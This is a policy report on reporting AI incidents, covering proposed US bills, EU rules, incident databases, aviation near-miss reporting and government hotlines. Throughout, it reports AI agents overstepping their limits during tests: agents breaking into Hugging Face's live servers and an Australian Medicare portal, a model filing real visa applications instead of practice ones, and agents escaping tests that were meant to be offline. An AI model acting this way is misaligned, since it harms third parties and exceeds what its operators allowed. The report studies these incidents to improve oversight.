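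As introduced, this bill would probably not have covered the breach that prompted it. It covers only incidents that happen outside red-teaming (deliberate attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) or other structured testing, and OpenAI has described the attack as part of an internal evaluation. Lieu could answer that the agents had left the test by the time they entered Hugging Face's live servers. But the bill also covers only systems offered to third parties, and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the breach.

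For GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, the obstacle is instead a requirement that the operator earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. If each new model counts as a separate system, no model could qualify in its first year on sale. Congress could fix the testing problem with one sentence that ends the exclusion when an agent enters a computer the tester has no permission to use.

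The **FRONTIER Act**, from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, combines incident reporting with independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The original version would bar states from imposing new reporting duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws and to require more incident reports, and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

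Anthropic has written a bill too and shared it privately with members of Congress. Developers would report major safety incidents to Commerce, and registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting. Its most useful idea is the duty on evaluators, who may see a danger that a developer would prefer to keep studying before reporting. Because Anthropic would be subject to these rules and one national rule would suit it better than several state ones, both the bill's duties and its limits need close scrutiny.

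### The 2026 cases under these rules

The table shows what the existing rules would have required in the four main cases. Where an event fell below a threshold or the law was not yet in force, the date is when notice would have been due if the rule had applied.

| | SB 53 (15 days) | RAISE Act (72 hours, from 2027) | EU code (5 days for a cybersecurity breach) | Control incident under the October practices? |
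|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, recognised 20 July | No, according to the state; otherwise 4 August | Probably not; otherwise 23 July | Arguably yes, by 25 July | Yes |
| Medicare portal, recognised by 12 August | No; otherwise 27 August | No; otherwise 15 August | Arguable; 17 August at the latest | Yes |
| Three organisations, recognition date not public | No | No | Arguable; no date | Yes |
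| US visa forms, recognition date not public | No | No | No | Yes |

OpenAI's report to the AI Office is the only notice in the four cases that a reporting law may have required. It may not have been required, because the attack may fall outside the Act's definition and the Act's rules may not cover an unreleased model. Stricter deadlines in California or New York would have made no difference, because neither state's reporting threshold was met. In the Medicare case, the EU code's five-day deadline would have produced a notice at least 24 days before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, but it would have gone to Brussels rather than to Australia.

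The visa forms fit the federal definition well even though no hacking took place. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, recounts that Anthropic had told the model to work on a practice form, and that the model filed on the live site when the practice version failed to load. According to MeriTalk, The New York Times dates all 20 applications to between May and August 2026. That weakens the case for the State Department official's date of August 2025 and favours the shorter of the two possible delays before Anthropic told officials.

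State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report certain events that raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. Whether the attack raised that risk enough to require a report is debatable, but it was the kind of event the bill described.

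### Objections to a stronger duty

A lower threshold could overwhelm the recipient with trivial reports. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Developers run a great many agents, and many of those agents probably test their limits in small ways. Nobody has published a count, so it is unclear how many reports a lower threshold would produce.

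*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the policy group GovAI, nevertheless recommends that reporting cover near-misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The two positions are compatible if only some events require an urgent message. An agent entering an outsider's system, or reaching the internet from a test meant to be closed, is serious enough for same-day notice and should be fairly rare. Developers could report lesser near-misses in a monthly batch.

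Legal exposure is a harder problem. Hoefer observes that a candid report records what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which would be very useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office and then faced an investigation. National Law Review advises companies to run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate, to keep them confidential in court. That is sensible for the company, but it may delay the first message to the government and make it vaguer.

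Officials have started to respond to this fear. In November, members of the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to set a 12-month limit on liability for cybersecurity incidents so that companies would report them, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, which cites Bloomberg. A month earlier, the task force had threatened unspecified consequences for companies that did not report incidents. GovAI prefers to pilot safe harbours, which protect those who report early and candidly.

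A safe harbour should protect the act of reporting, so that prosecutors can't use the notice as evidence. It shouldn't excuse the breach itself, because victims would then be left worse off so that the government could get information. This is somewhat urgent because the 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which legally protects companies that share information about digital threats, expires in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

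Companies and governments worry about leaks for different reasons. A report might describe a security hole that others could use, or reveal a model's abilities to a competitor. An urgent notice should leave those details out, since the recipient needs the affected systems, the time and a telephone number. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The fuller reports that follow are riskier, and the exemption doesn't protect them from hackers.

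Finally, the notice may reach an office that can't use it. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to open an email. CAISI has few people. A NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Senate appropriators have proposed more than $60 million for CISA to fill critical positions, MeriTalk reports, but Congress had not approved it as of mid-November.

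The person who takes the first call needs only to know whom to wake up. CISA and NSA already handle cyber emergencies and could answer these calls at little extra cost, with CAISI's specialists available when needed. With a single number, the developer also wouldn't have to choose an agency. This arrangement wouldn't give the government enough experts for a long emergency, such as a stolen model being used for weeks.

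### Would notification change anything?

Notification could tell the government a great deal that it would not otherwise know. In the Medicare case, only OpenAI knew about the incident. California's and New York's thresholds would not require a company to disclose such an incident, but developers that followed the October practices would disclose it.

The government would probably learn of a break-in too late to stop it unless developers had reported earlier escapes from testing. It could still be in time to close the security hole or warn other victims. For a stolen model, a deadline of 72 hours or five days would be adequate if the theft itself had to be reported. These laws don't cover a stray military craft, because the warning would have to come from the armed forces that operate it.

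The recipient can act on a notice if it names the affected systems and someone has the authority to forward it. When the victim is in another country, this depends on a link between governments that none of the domestic laws creates.

When a company and an agency are in court against each other, a clear legal duty to notify works better than a vague demand, because it gives the company's lawyers a reason to tell it to send the notice.

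The Super Intelligence Force has named no penalty for noncompliance. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone would rarely persuade a developer to make an embarrassing disclosure. Only the EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, is likely to matter much to a company's finances.

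## Shared records of AI incidents

A shared record helps people avoid accidents that others have already had. In the spring of 2026, at least three developers had much the same accident. From April, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests. The models' instructions described an offline simulation, but according to Parnes, a misunderstanding with an outside partner left the test machines connected to the internet. Parnes dates the Gemini break-ins at three companies to May. OpenAI's first warning came on about 26 May, some six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

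Of the three, only OpenAI seems to have noticed its problem at the time. If OpenAI had shared a paragraph about it in late May, the other developers would have had a reason to check whether their own tests were really offline. Anthropic might then have found its April break-ins weeks earlier.

### From an event to a lesson

The developer's staff usually hold the best evidence about an incident, but automated alarms miss many incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite research on generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. A good reporting form therefore lets someone without access to the logs at least start filling it in.

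An editor then checks that the event happened, that an AI system played a part in it, and that the collection doesn't already hold it under another name. Duplicates are common. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered reports of failures by AI agents, found 602 candidates, and merged 115 of them into other entries, which left 487.

Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident, which Sidhu and colleagues list among the field's unsolved problems. For example, Anthropic's model filed 20 visa applications over several months because of the same fault, and these could be counted as one incident or 20.

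Finally, someone has to read the record and act on it. The federal practices of October 2026 recommend that a developer replay an incident against its repaired controls before restarting the system, according to National Law Review. Another company could run a similar test on its own controls if it had the transcript. Its results might differ from the developer's, because AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this problem and asked for common formats for incident records.

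### What the public databases hold

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide what to admit. A snapshot analysed in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) held 1,365 incident records. The database offers several classification schemes because its founders expected reasonable people to classify the same event differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole collection, so a reader can't rely on the labels to find every case of an agent escaping from a test.

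*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's standard form, which has 29 fields chosen from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. Seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, details of the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, and the names of the system and its developer are optional. This lets a member of the public file a report without knowing which model runs a chatbot, but a record without those details is of little use to an engineer.

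The OECD also runs the public monitor mentioned earlier, which draws on news reports. In March 2025 Perset and colleagues said the OECD planned to accept public submissions, but in July 2026 Sidhu and colleagues still described the monitor as relying on the media.

Because the databases depend on press reports, they record most incidents only after the public knows about them. The Medicare breach, for example, could hardly have entered either collection before Australia's prime minister announced it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases miss unreported cases and contain too many involving large, English-speaking companies. That makes them a poor guide to incidents in China.

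*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that incident counts are a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so many incidents go unreported. This is fair for totals but doesn't help compare companies. In *Whose Risks Count?*, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI might be more careless than its rivals, or it might have more users and more reporters watching it.

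Kumar and colleagues built their registry because the general databases don't consistently record how an agent failed. Each entry has fields for the tools the agent could use, what started the event and which safeguards were in place. No attacker was involved in 92 of the 487 incidents, and 87 of those 92 caused real harm. The researchers compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, and found that every InjecAgent case begins with an attacker. A developer that relied on that test alone would not check for failures that involve no attacker, such as the one that affected Hugging Face.

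Nobody could have drawn this lesson from a single incident, but it doesn't show how often agents fail. Among entries on generative systems that acted by themselves, 24% involved actual harm. That figure rises to 40% without the ten largest sources, so it depends heavily on who publishes what.

### What developers tell each other

Developers have much better evidence than journalists, and some, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share it privately as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise AI safety or security, unauthorised access to models or tampering with them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found it unclear how members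 implement and use the agreement. Without a public count of what has been exchanged, outsiders can't tell whether members are actively sharing information.

The three categories also don't fit the 2026 break-ins well. They cover the software flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited, and perhaps the agents' hacking ability, but they don't clearly cover the fact most useful to other developers, that a test everyone thought was closed had a way out.

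Under the G7 Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD dates to February 2025, companies describe how they manage risk and update their answers each year. It is not an incident-reporting scheme. Twenty organisations in ten countries tested it before the launch, and Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that promised to take part in the first round, due in April 2025. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The reports can show that a company has a procedure for handling incidents, but not whether the procedure worked in a particular case.

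| Scheme | Where the content comes from | Who can read it | Scale | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and published reports | Anyone | 1,365 records in the snapshot above | No classification covers every record |
| OECD monitor | News reports | Anyone | Global media coverage | Misses what the press misses |
| Agent Incident Registry | Security advisories, company disclosures, research and press | Anyone | 487 records, 2022 to September 2026 | Can't show how often agents fail |
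| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Members | Not public | Escapes from tests may fall outside it |
| Hiroshima framework | Participating organisations | Anyone | 20 organisations in the pilot | Describes practices, not incidents |

### Proposals to share records between governments

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a declaration that asks governments for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its 22 initial signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya.

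The signatories also want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch, and that the text isn't binding. Washington and Beijing agreed on their own incident channel that same week. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly*, an Indian opinion piece, complains that the two have "built a private room for themselves". The absence of the United States matters especially for incident records because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American companies. The signatories can share what their own hospitals and agencies notice, but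 they would depend on voluntary disclosure or EU law to see the developers' logs.

Matthias Spielkamp of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years, while governments could enforce existing European and anti-hacking laws now (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). This is a good objection to waiting for a new UN institution but a weaker one to sharing records, since a few governments could agree on a common form and start next month.

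A smaller group of nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face, took a step in that direction by signing a declaration in Paris on 9 November. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. On incidents, they only "recognize the value" of aligning their classifications, sharing timely information and exploring whether a mechanism would help. The repository of test results could later hold incident records too, if the signatories wanted it to.

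The United States and China would need their own incident-reporting system. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short memo, suggests that each government report a serious incident within 48 hours through existing secure contacts. The report would describe the model, the failure, its impact, whether the problem is contained, and the next steps. A working group of developers from both countries would review it. Reporting would be voluntary and confidential, and would not lead to punishment.

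The thresholds need work. The memo calls for notice if an incident kills or seriously harms more than one person, causes losses of more than $200,000, or seriously breaches critical infrastructure or disrupts it for more than an hour. A single fraud with a cloned voice could exceed the financial threshold. The Medicare breach might not meet any of the thresholds, unless the two governments counted a statistics portal as critical infrastructure. The memo also asks for follow-up measures within 48 hours, when a developer may still be working out what its agent did.

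Elmgren and Koh suggest that the two countries could base a shared template on the OECD's form and the AI Incident Database. They also want regular non-emergency exchanges to keep a channel working. Incidents that are already public would suit these exchanges, because neither government would reveal anything new by discussing them.

### How aviation learns from close calls

On 1 December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and their airliner hit a mountain ridge, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same ridge. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

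The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, started a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the FAA handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The FAA still funds the programme.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts read each one and may call the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information and send the reporter a slip proving they filed a report. If a hazard looks urgent, the analysts alert whoever can fix it. They also publish a searchable database and a newsletter.

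The FAA normally waives fines and licence suspensions for someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since it began.

It is harder to prove that the system made flying safer. As Kumar and colleagues point out, NASA says its reports can't be used to measure how often problems occur or whether they are becoming more common. Airline deaths in the United States have fallen a great deal since the 1970s, but better training and the cockpit ground-warning alarms that the FAA required after the TWA crash may also have helped. The better evidence is the small problems that get fixed after a pilot reports them, such as when NASA passes on a report of a confusing runway marking or a chart error and the airport or publisher corrects it.

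### Whether AI developers could copy it

Tsipursky, in *AI near misses*, argues that AI should have the kind of near-miss reporting that Australia uses in aviation and healthcare. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system like this for AI. Aviation reporting depends on conditions that AI developers only partly meet.

By Parnes's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026. He estimates that the real total is over 80. He co-founded a security company, so he has some interest in a high number. Even 80 cases are few compared with aviation's 100,000 reports a year. Near misses would add many more, and AI incidents may be more alike than aviation incidents because thousands of agents can run on the same model. A small collection could still reveal a shared fault, as the three leaky tests in spring 2026 suggest.

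NASA can keep a pilot who reports an incident anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. But if a report described a swarm of agents attacking a website for AI developers, most readers would guess within seconds that it involved OpenAI, even with the company's name removed. Removing names could still protect an employee who reported a close call, because many people might know about it.

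The FAA can promise pilots leniency for reporting because it is the body that would otherwise punish them. A developer might face a state attorney general, the EU's AI Office, a foreign government and private lawsuits, and no single regulator could protect it from all of them. An aviation-style waiver would also exclude accidents and possible crimes, so it wouldn't cover the attack on Hugging Face. In aviation, independent investigators examine accidents, while NASA's system mostly collects close calls. GovAI wants near misses reported and recommends independent investigations of serious AI incidents. Under this division, OpenAI's alert of 26 May should have gone to a confidential reporting system and the July attack to independent investigators.

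The best host for shared incident records would probably be an existing safety body with no power over developers, if one would take on the job. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to the companies that would be reporting incidents. CAISI has the advantage of not punishing companies, but its staff now report informally to the White House. The OECD has a suitable reporting form, but China isn't a member. NIST plans a community of interest to exchange lessons about incidents, according to MeriTalk, but a discussion group would need analysts and secure storage before it could do what NASA does.

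A confidential scheme for reporting near misses is therefore worth trying among a few developers, with modest expectations. It would work more like a small group of airlines whose safety managers know each other and agree not to use what they hear against one another than like NASA's system, where the many people reporting are anonymous strangers.

### A record of the Medicare breach

The table lists what a useful record of OpenAI's break-in at the Medicare portal might contain. The fields draw on the OECD's form, the agent registry and the October practices.

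| Field | Entry | Who might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's task | Research medical spending | Nobody, since OpenAI has described it |
| Model and version | An internal agent; version not public | OpenAI, especially if the model is unreleased |
| Cause | No known attacker; the agent had failed to get data from another health body | Nobody |
| Tools and permissions | Internet access; other details not public | OpenAI, because they show how it runs its agents |
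| Steps the agent took | Full transcript, including its reasoning | OpenAI, because rivals could learn from it |
| Weakness in the portal | Confirmed by Services Australia on 15 September | Australia, at least until it is fixed |
| Safeguards that failed | Nothing stopped the agent; a later search found the break-in | OpenAI, because of lawsuits and because attackers could use the details |
| Data taken | Public and non-public files; no evidence of access to patient records | Australia |
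| Who knew, and when | Break-in on 19 June, recognised by 12 August, notice sent on 10 September and opened the next day | Both, because both were slow |
| Repairs | What each side changed afterwards | Nobody, but outsiders can't easily check |

OpenAI would lose little by sharing most of what newspapers have already printed. Other developers would learn more from the tools, the transcript and the failed safeguards, which OpenAI has the most reason to withhold. A company could fill in all seven of the OECD's mandatory fields without revealing any of them.

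Keeping two versions of the record would solve part of the problem. OpenAI could give the full version to a trusted host and publish a shorter one, and Australia could add the portal's weakness once its engineers had fixed it. Software companies already work in much the same way. Of the 487 entries in the agent registry, 199 come from flaws that researchers or companies disclosed responsibly, usually after the supplier had a chance to fix them.

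Late notification can also mean that evidence is lost. Parnes says that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia 83 days after the break-in, so an agency with that policy would have had about a week to save its logs. A shared record needs logs from both sides, because the developer's show what its agent tried to do and the victim's show what happened.

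### What records could do in an emergency

Shared records would need to include near misses and developers' own evidence to give other developers information they can't get elsewhere. Public incident databases mostly repeat the news, though they help people spot patterns, such as failures without an attacker, that they miss when they read one story at a time.

A record written weeks after a break-in can't help the first victim, but it could prevent a second break-in, provided other developers receive an early version within days and their engineers have the authority to pause a test. It would do nothing about a stray military craft, and armed forces would be unlikely to share such records with a rival. For a stolen model, a record prepared beforehand would be more useful than one written afterwards, because banks and hospitals could start looking for the model's activity on the first day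 if the developer had already described how to recognise it.

Public databases would keep working if US-China relations collapsed, because they need neither government's permission. A bilateral exchange of records would probably be among the first things to stop. Diplomatic conflict would affect the companies' private sharing less, but commercial rivalry is a greater risk to it, particularly when one member could embarrass another.

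None of the existing schemes penalises developers for not reporting incidents. But published records might eventually make it legally risky to ignore other developers' accidents. Hoefer expects courts to use incident records to tell foreseeable failures from new ones. If a company's agent escapes through an opening that another developer described six months earlier, the company will struggle to claim that nobody could have known.

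## Whether existing hotlines have been used

When the people at risk are in another country, a developer's warning may have to go through a hotline between governments. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963 and used it in at least 11 episodes during the Cold War. The hotlines between Washington and Beijing work on ordinary days, but Chinese officials have not answered in most known crises.

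### Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its reports home by commercial telegram. Ruhl quotes the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalling that the staff prayed the messenger would not stop to chat with a girl. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020) describes Kennedy and his advisers puzzling over contradictory letters from Khrushchev.

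The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had suggested a direct link in 1958, and both governments had made proposals by mid-1962, before the crisis. The talks then stalled until the crisis gave both sides a reason to finish them. They signed an agreement in June 1963.

The Washington–Moscow hotline consisted of teleprinters in the Pentagon and the Kremlin, though it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Each side wrote in its own language and the other translated. Negotiators preferred writing because a hasty remark or a bad translation could make a crisis worse. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, the link cut the time for a message between leaders from hours to minutes, and operators tested it daily. Proposals for AI often copy the risk reduction centers of 1987 and a 1971 agreement to report nuclear accidents over the hotline.

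Neither government has published a full list of the line's uses. The two are known to have used it during the 1967 and 1973 wars in the Middle East, during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan, and several times under Ronald Reagan. Scholars can readily read the messages from only one crisis, the Six-Day War of June 1967 between Israel and its Arab neighbors. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) examines the 19 messages that President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, exchanged over six days.

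The line worked best on 8 June, when Israel attacked an American surveillance ship, the USS Liberty, and killed 34 people. American forces hurried to the ship, and Johnson told Kosygin that they were not moving against Soviet forces in the Mediterranean, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. Kosygin, who first learned of the attack from this message, passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. This closely resembles the emergency of the stray military craft, since Moscow could see the forces moving but not why.

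On 6 June Johnson used the line to object to Soviet press reports that American aircraft were fighting alongside Israel. In response, Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which found no sign of this, and the Soviet press dropped the accusation. Kosygin never told Johnson the result, so American diplomats kept rebutting it.

The other messages are less encouraging. Neither side used the line during the three weeks of tension before the war. Kosygin's first message, on 5 June, was so vague that it could have gone through ordinary diplomatic channels. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders drafted it before the fighting began, to buy time for their Arab allies. They infer this from the message's tone and timing, and Soviet records may never settle the question.

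On 10 June Kosygin threatened military action unless Israel stopped fighting. He and Johnson exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no counter-threat and told him that Israel was about to stop, which it did. The hotline had sped up the threat as well as Johnson's reply. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders that day to sound out an American official on how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention. By the time they met for lunch, the leaders' messages had made the question pointless.

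### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders in April 1998 and a defence link in February 2008. A cybercrime hotline followed in 2016.

The defence link may not always require the 48 hours' notice that Elmgren and Koh describe. According to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), one government requests a call and the other has 48 hours or more to respond, but nothing stops officials from talking at once. If so, a willing minister could discuss a stray craft within minutes.

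The table draws mainly on Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, with the 2009 case from Fortune.

| Episode | What happened | Failed, refused or worked? |
|---|---|---|
| 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin takes no call from Bill Clinton for several days | Refused |
| 2001: US and Chinese military aircraft collide near Hainan | American calls go unanswered for 12 hours or more | Refused |
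| 2009: Chinese vessels surround a US surveillance ship | The phone rings unanswered; the militaries talk about 24 hours later | Unanswered, reason unknown |
| 2016: a Chinese vessel seizes a US underwater drone | The Chinese crew acknowledge American radio messages, then ignore them | Defence link apparently not tried |
| 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassures his Chinese counterpart | Worked |
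| 2022: House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cannot reach their counterparts | Refused |
| 2023: a US fighter shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declines Austin's call | Refused |

No one in these accounts blames the equipment. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up test calls and accepted holiday greetings. When Americans raised anything sensitive, he said, the staff promised to call back once their leaders were ready, but did not.

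The 2001 case is the least clear. Pacific Forum (2022) writes that the leaders' line went unused and that China answered no calls for 24 hours. The American Foreign Policy Council says it took 12 hours for the US ambassador to get a meeting at the foreign ministry. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* says President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. The accounts may measure different delays, but all of them describe China not responding for hours while it held an American crew.

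In 2020 Milley, then the most senior American military officer, reportedly promised China that he would call before any attack. Unofficial contacts helped as well as the hotline. Freeman and McFarland say these contacts had already told the US defence department about Chinese fears, so Milley knew what he needed to deny.

Sources also disagree about whether Beijing formally suspended the defence link in 2022, though the distinction would have made little difference to an American officer trying to call. Elmgren and Koh say the link was only dormant. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that it was suspended until the two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023.

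If the balloon was the civilian weather balloon that China claimed, it was a stray-craft emergency with the roles reversed. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, thinks a quick call could have prevented the crisis. That seems optimistic about Austin's call, because the Americans had already shot the balloon down and China objected to the shooting itself. A call from Beijing when the balloon first strayed would have had a better chance of preventing the crisis.

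### Silence as a message

Chinese officials may leave a call unanswered for practical reasons, even if Beijing badly wants to reply. Freeman and McFarland explain that no one in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until top leaders have agreed on a position, which can take days. A junior officer who improvised could face accusations of foreign influence.

Governments also sometimes decline hotline calls deliberately. China's defence ministry said it declined the balloon call because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for talks. According to an analysis by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Balloon burst hopes for US-China trust-building. What now?*, Chinese leaders use hotlines to show resolve, assign blame and stall until they have more leverage. Answering a call can end the pressure before they gain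 that leverage.

Chinese leaders also object that hotlines encourage American forces to operate close to China's coast by making it safer to do so. They see hotlines as seatbelts for speeders, in the phrase that gave Freeman and McFarland their title. In this view, an easy apology after every close call would make the next one more likely. The argument has some force when hotlines are used for routine military patrols, but much less when they are used to warn that a company's AI agent has escaped, because no American policy depends on agents escaping.

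China has nonetheless been keen to negotiate new arrangements. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Their working group met for the fourth time on 2–3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). This time the delay came mainly from the American side. Kommersant's *SCMP*, also relaying the South China Morning Post, says that Beijing proposed the memorandum and that the Pentagon, White House and State Department disagreed about its scope.

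Info7's *Estados Unidos y China negocian pacto ante crisis militares* found that, on the eve of the leaders' summit of 18–19 November, no signing had been announced and no one had publicly explained who could activate the new channels. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) does not list a memorandum among the summit's results. Even a signed memorandum would be weak evidence that the channels will be used in the next crisis, because Freeman and McFarland find that Beijing often negotiates such agreements to repair relations after one crisis and then ignores them in the next.

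### Links that rivals use routinely

Lower-level military contacts have a better record. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly harassed each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, crews must keep clear of the other side's ships, must not simulate attacks on them, and should signal what they are about to do. Each navy sends its complaints through naval attachés, and delegations meet every year to review them.

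The meetings continued even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Washington cut many other contacts. Dangerous encounters became less common in the 1970s, although relations were improving anyway. The agreement could not settle real disputes, and in 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. Still, officers who had to sail near each other again had a practical reason to keep talking, and could do so without involving their leaders.

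The United States and China have a similar arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, and have had rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. Beijing cancelled the maritime talks after Pelosi's visit. The two sides later resumed them and met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026). The talks cover ships and aircraft, but the published account does not mention autonomous craft.

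During the war in Syria, American and Russian officers used a line for their air operations as often as ten or twelve times a day, Miller notes. Their governments backed opposite sides, but neither air force wanted a collision. Thirty-three telephone lines connect North and South Korea, but the North stopped answering in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and didn't reply again until 3 January 2018.

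The closest thing to a hotline for AI incidents is the cyber link that the United States and Russia set up in 2013. The Obama administration reportedly used it in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. This is weak evidence of how such a link would work in an accident, because the message accused the government that received it.

### Why the record is hard to read

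Most crisis messages are secret, so the public record probably under-counts successful exchanges, especially between Washington and Beijing. Milley's promise became widely known almost a year later, through a book by two journalists, while a refused call can become news within days because the caller has good reason to complain.

Officials also have reasons to overstate success. A treaty history, FAS's *Hotline*, says the Moscow link "has proved its worth" and cites American messages about fleet movements during the 1967 war. The United States did send those messages, but Kosygin sent his ultimatum over the same line two days later. Other diplomatic channels were also open throughout the war, so the outcome cannot be credited to the hotline alone.

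Comparing years with and without calls would also mislead, because governments talk more when relations are already improving. The American and Chinese defence chiefs spoke in April 2024 as part of a wider effort to repair relations (Robertson, 2024, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*). Robertson also reported that the Chinese minister refused to meet his American counterpart, Lloyd Austin, that November, the first such breakdown in a year.

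### Do hotlines help?

Miller calls the hotline a desirable insurance policy. It costs very little compared with the war it might help avoid, so it can be worth having even if it helps only once in decades. The Liberty message and Milley's reassurance are good evidence that a communication link can correct a dangerous misunderstanding.

Sceptics can point to a longer list of unanswered calls, several of them made in the kind of emergency the lines were meant for. A hotline may also do harm if officials wrongly expect it to work, because they may take risks assuming they can explain themselves later, or neglect other ways of getting a message through. A caller might even mistake a delay caused by a slow political system for preparations to attack.

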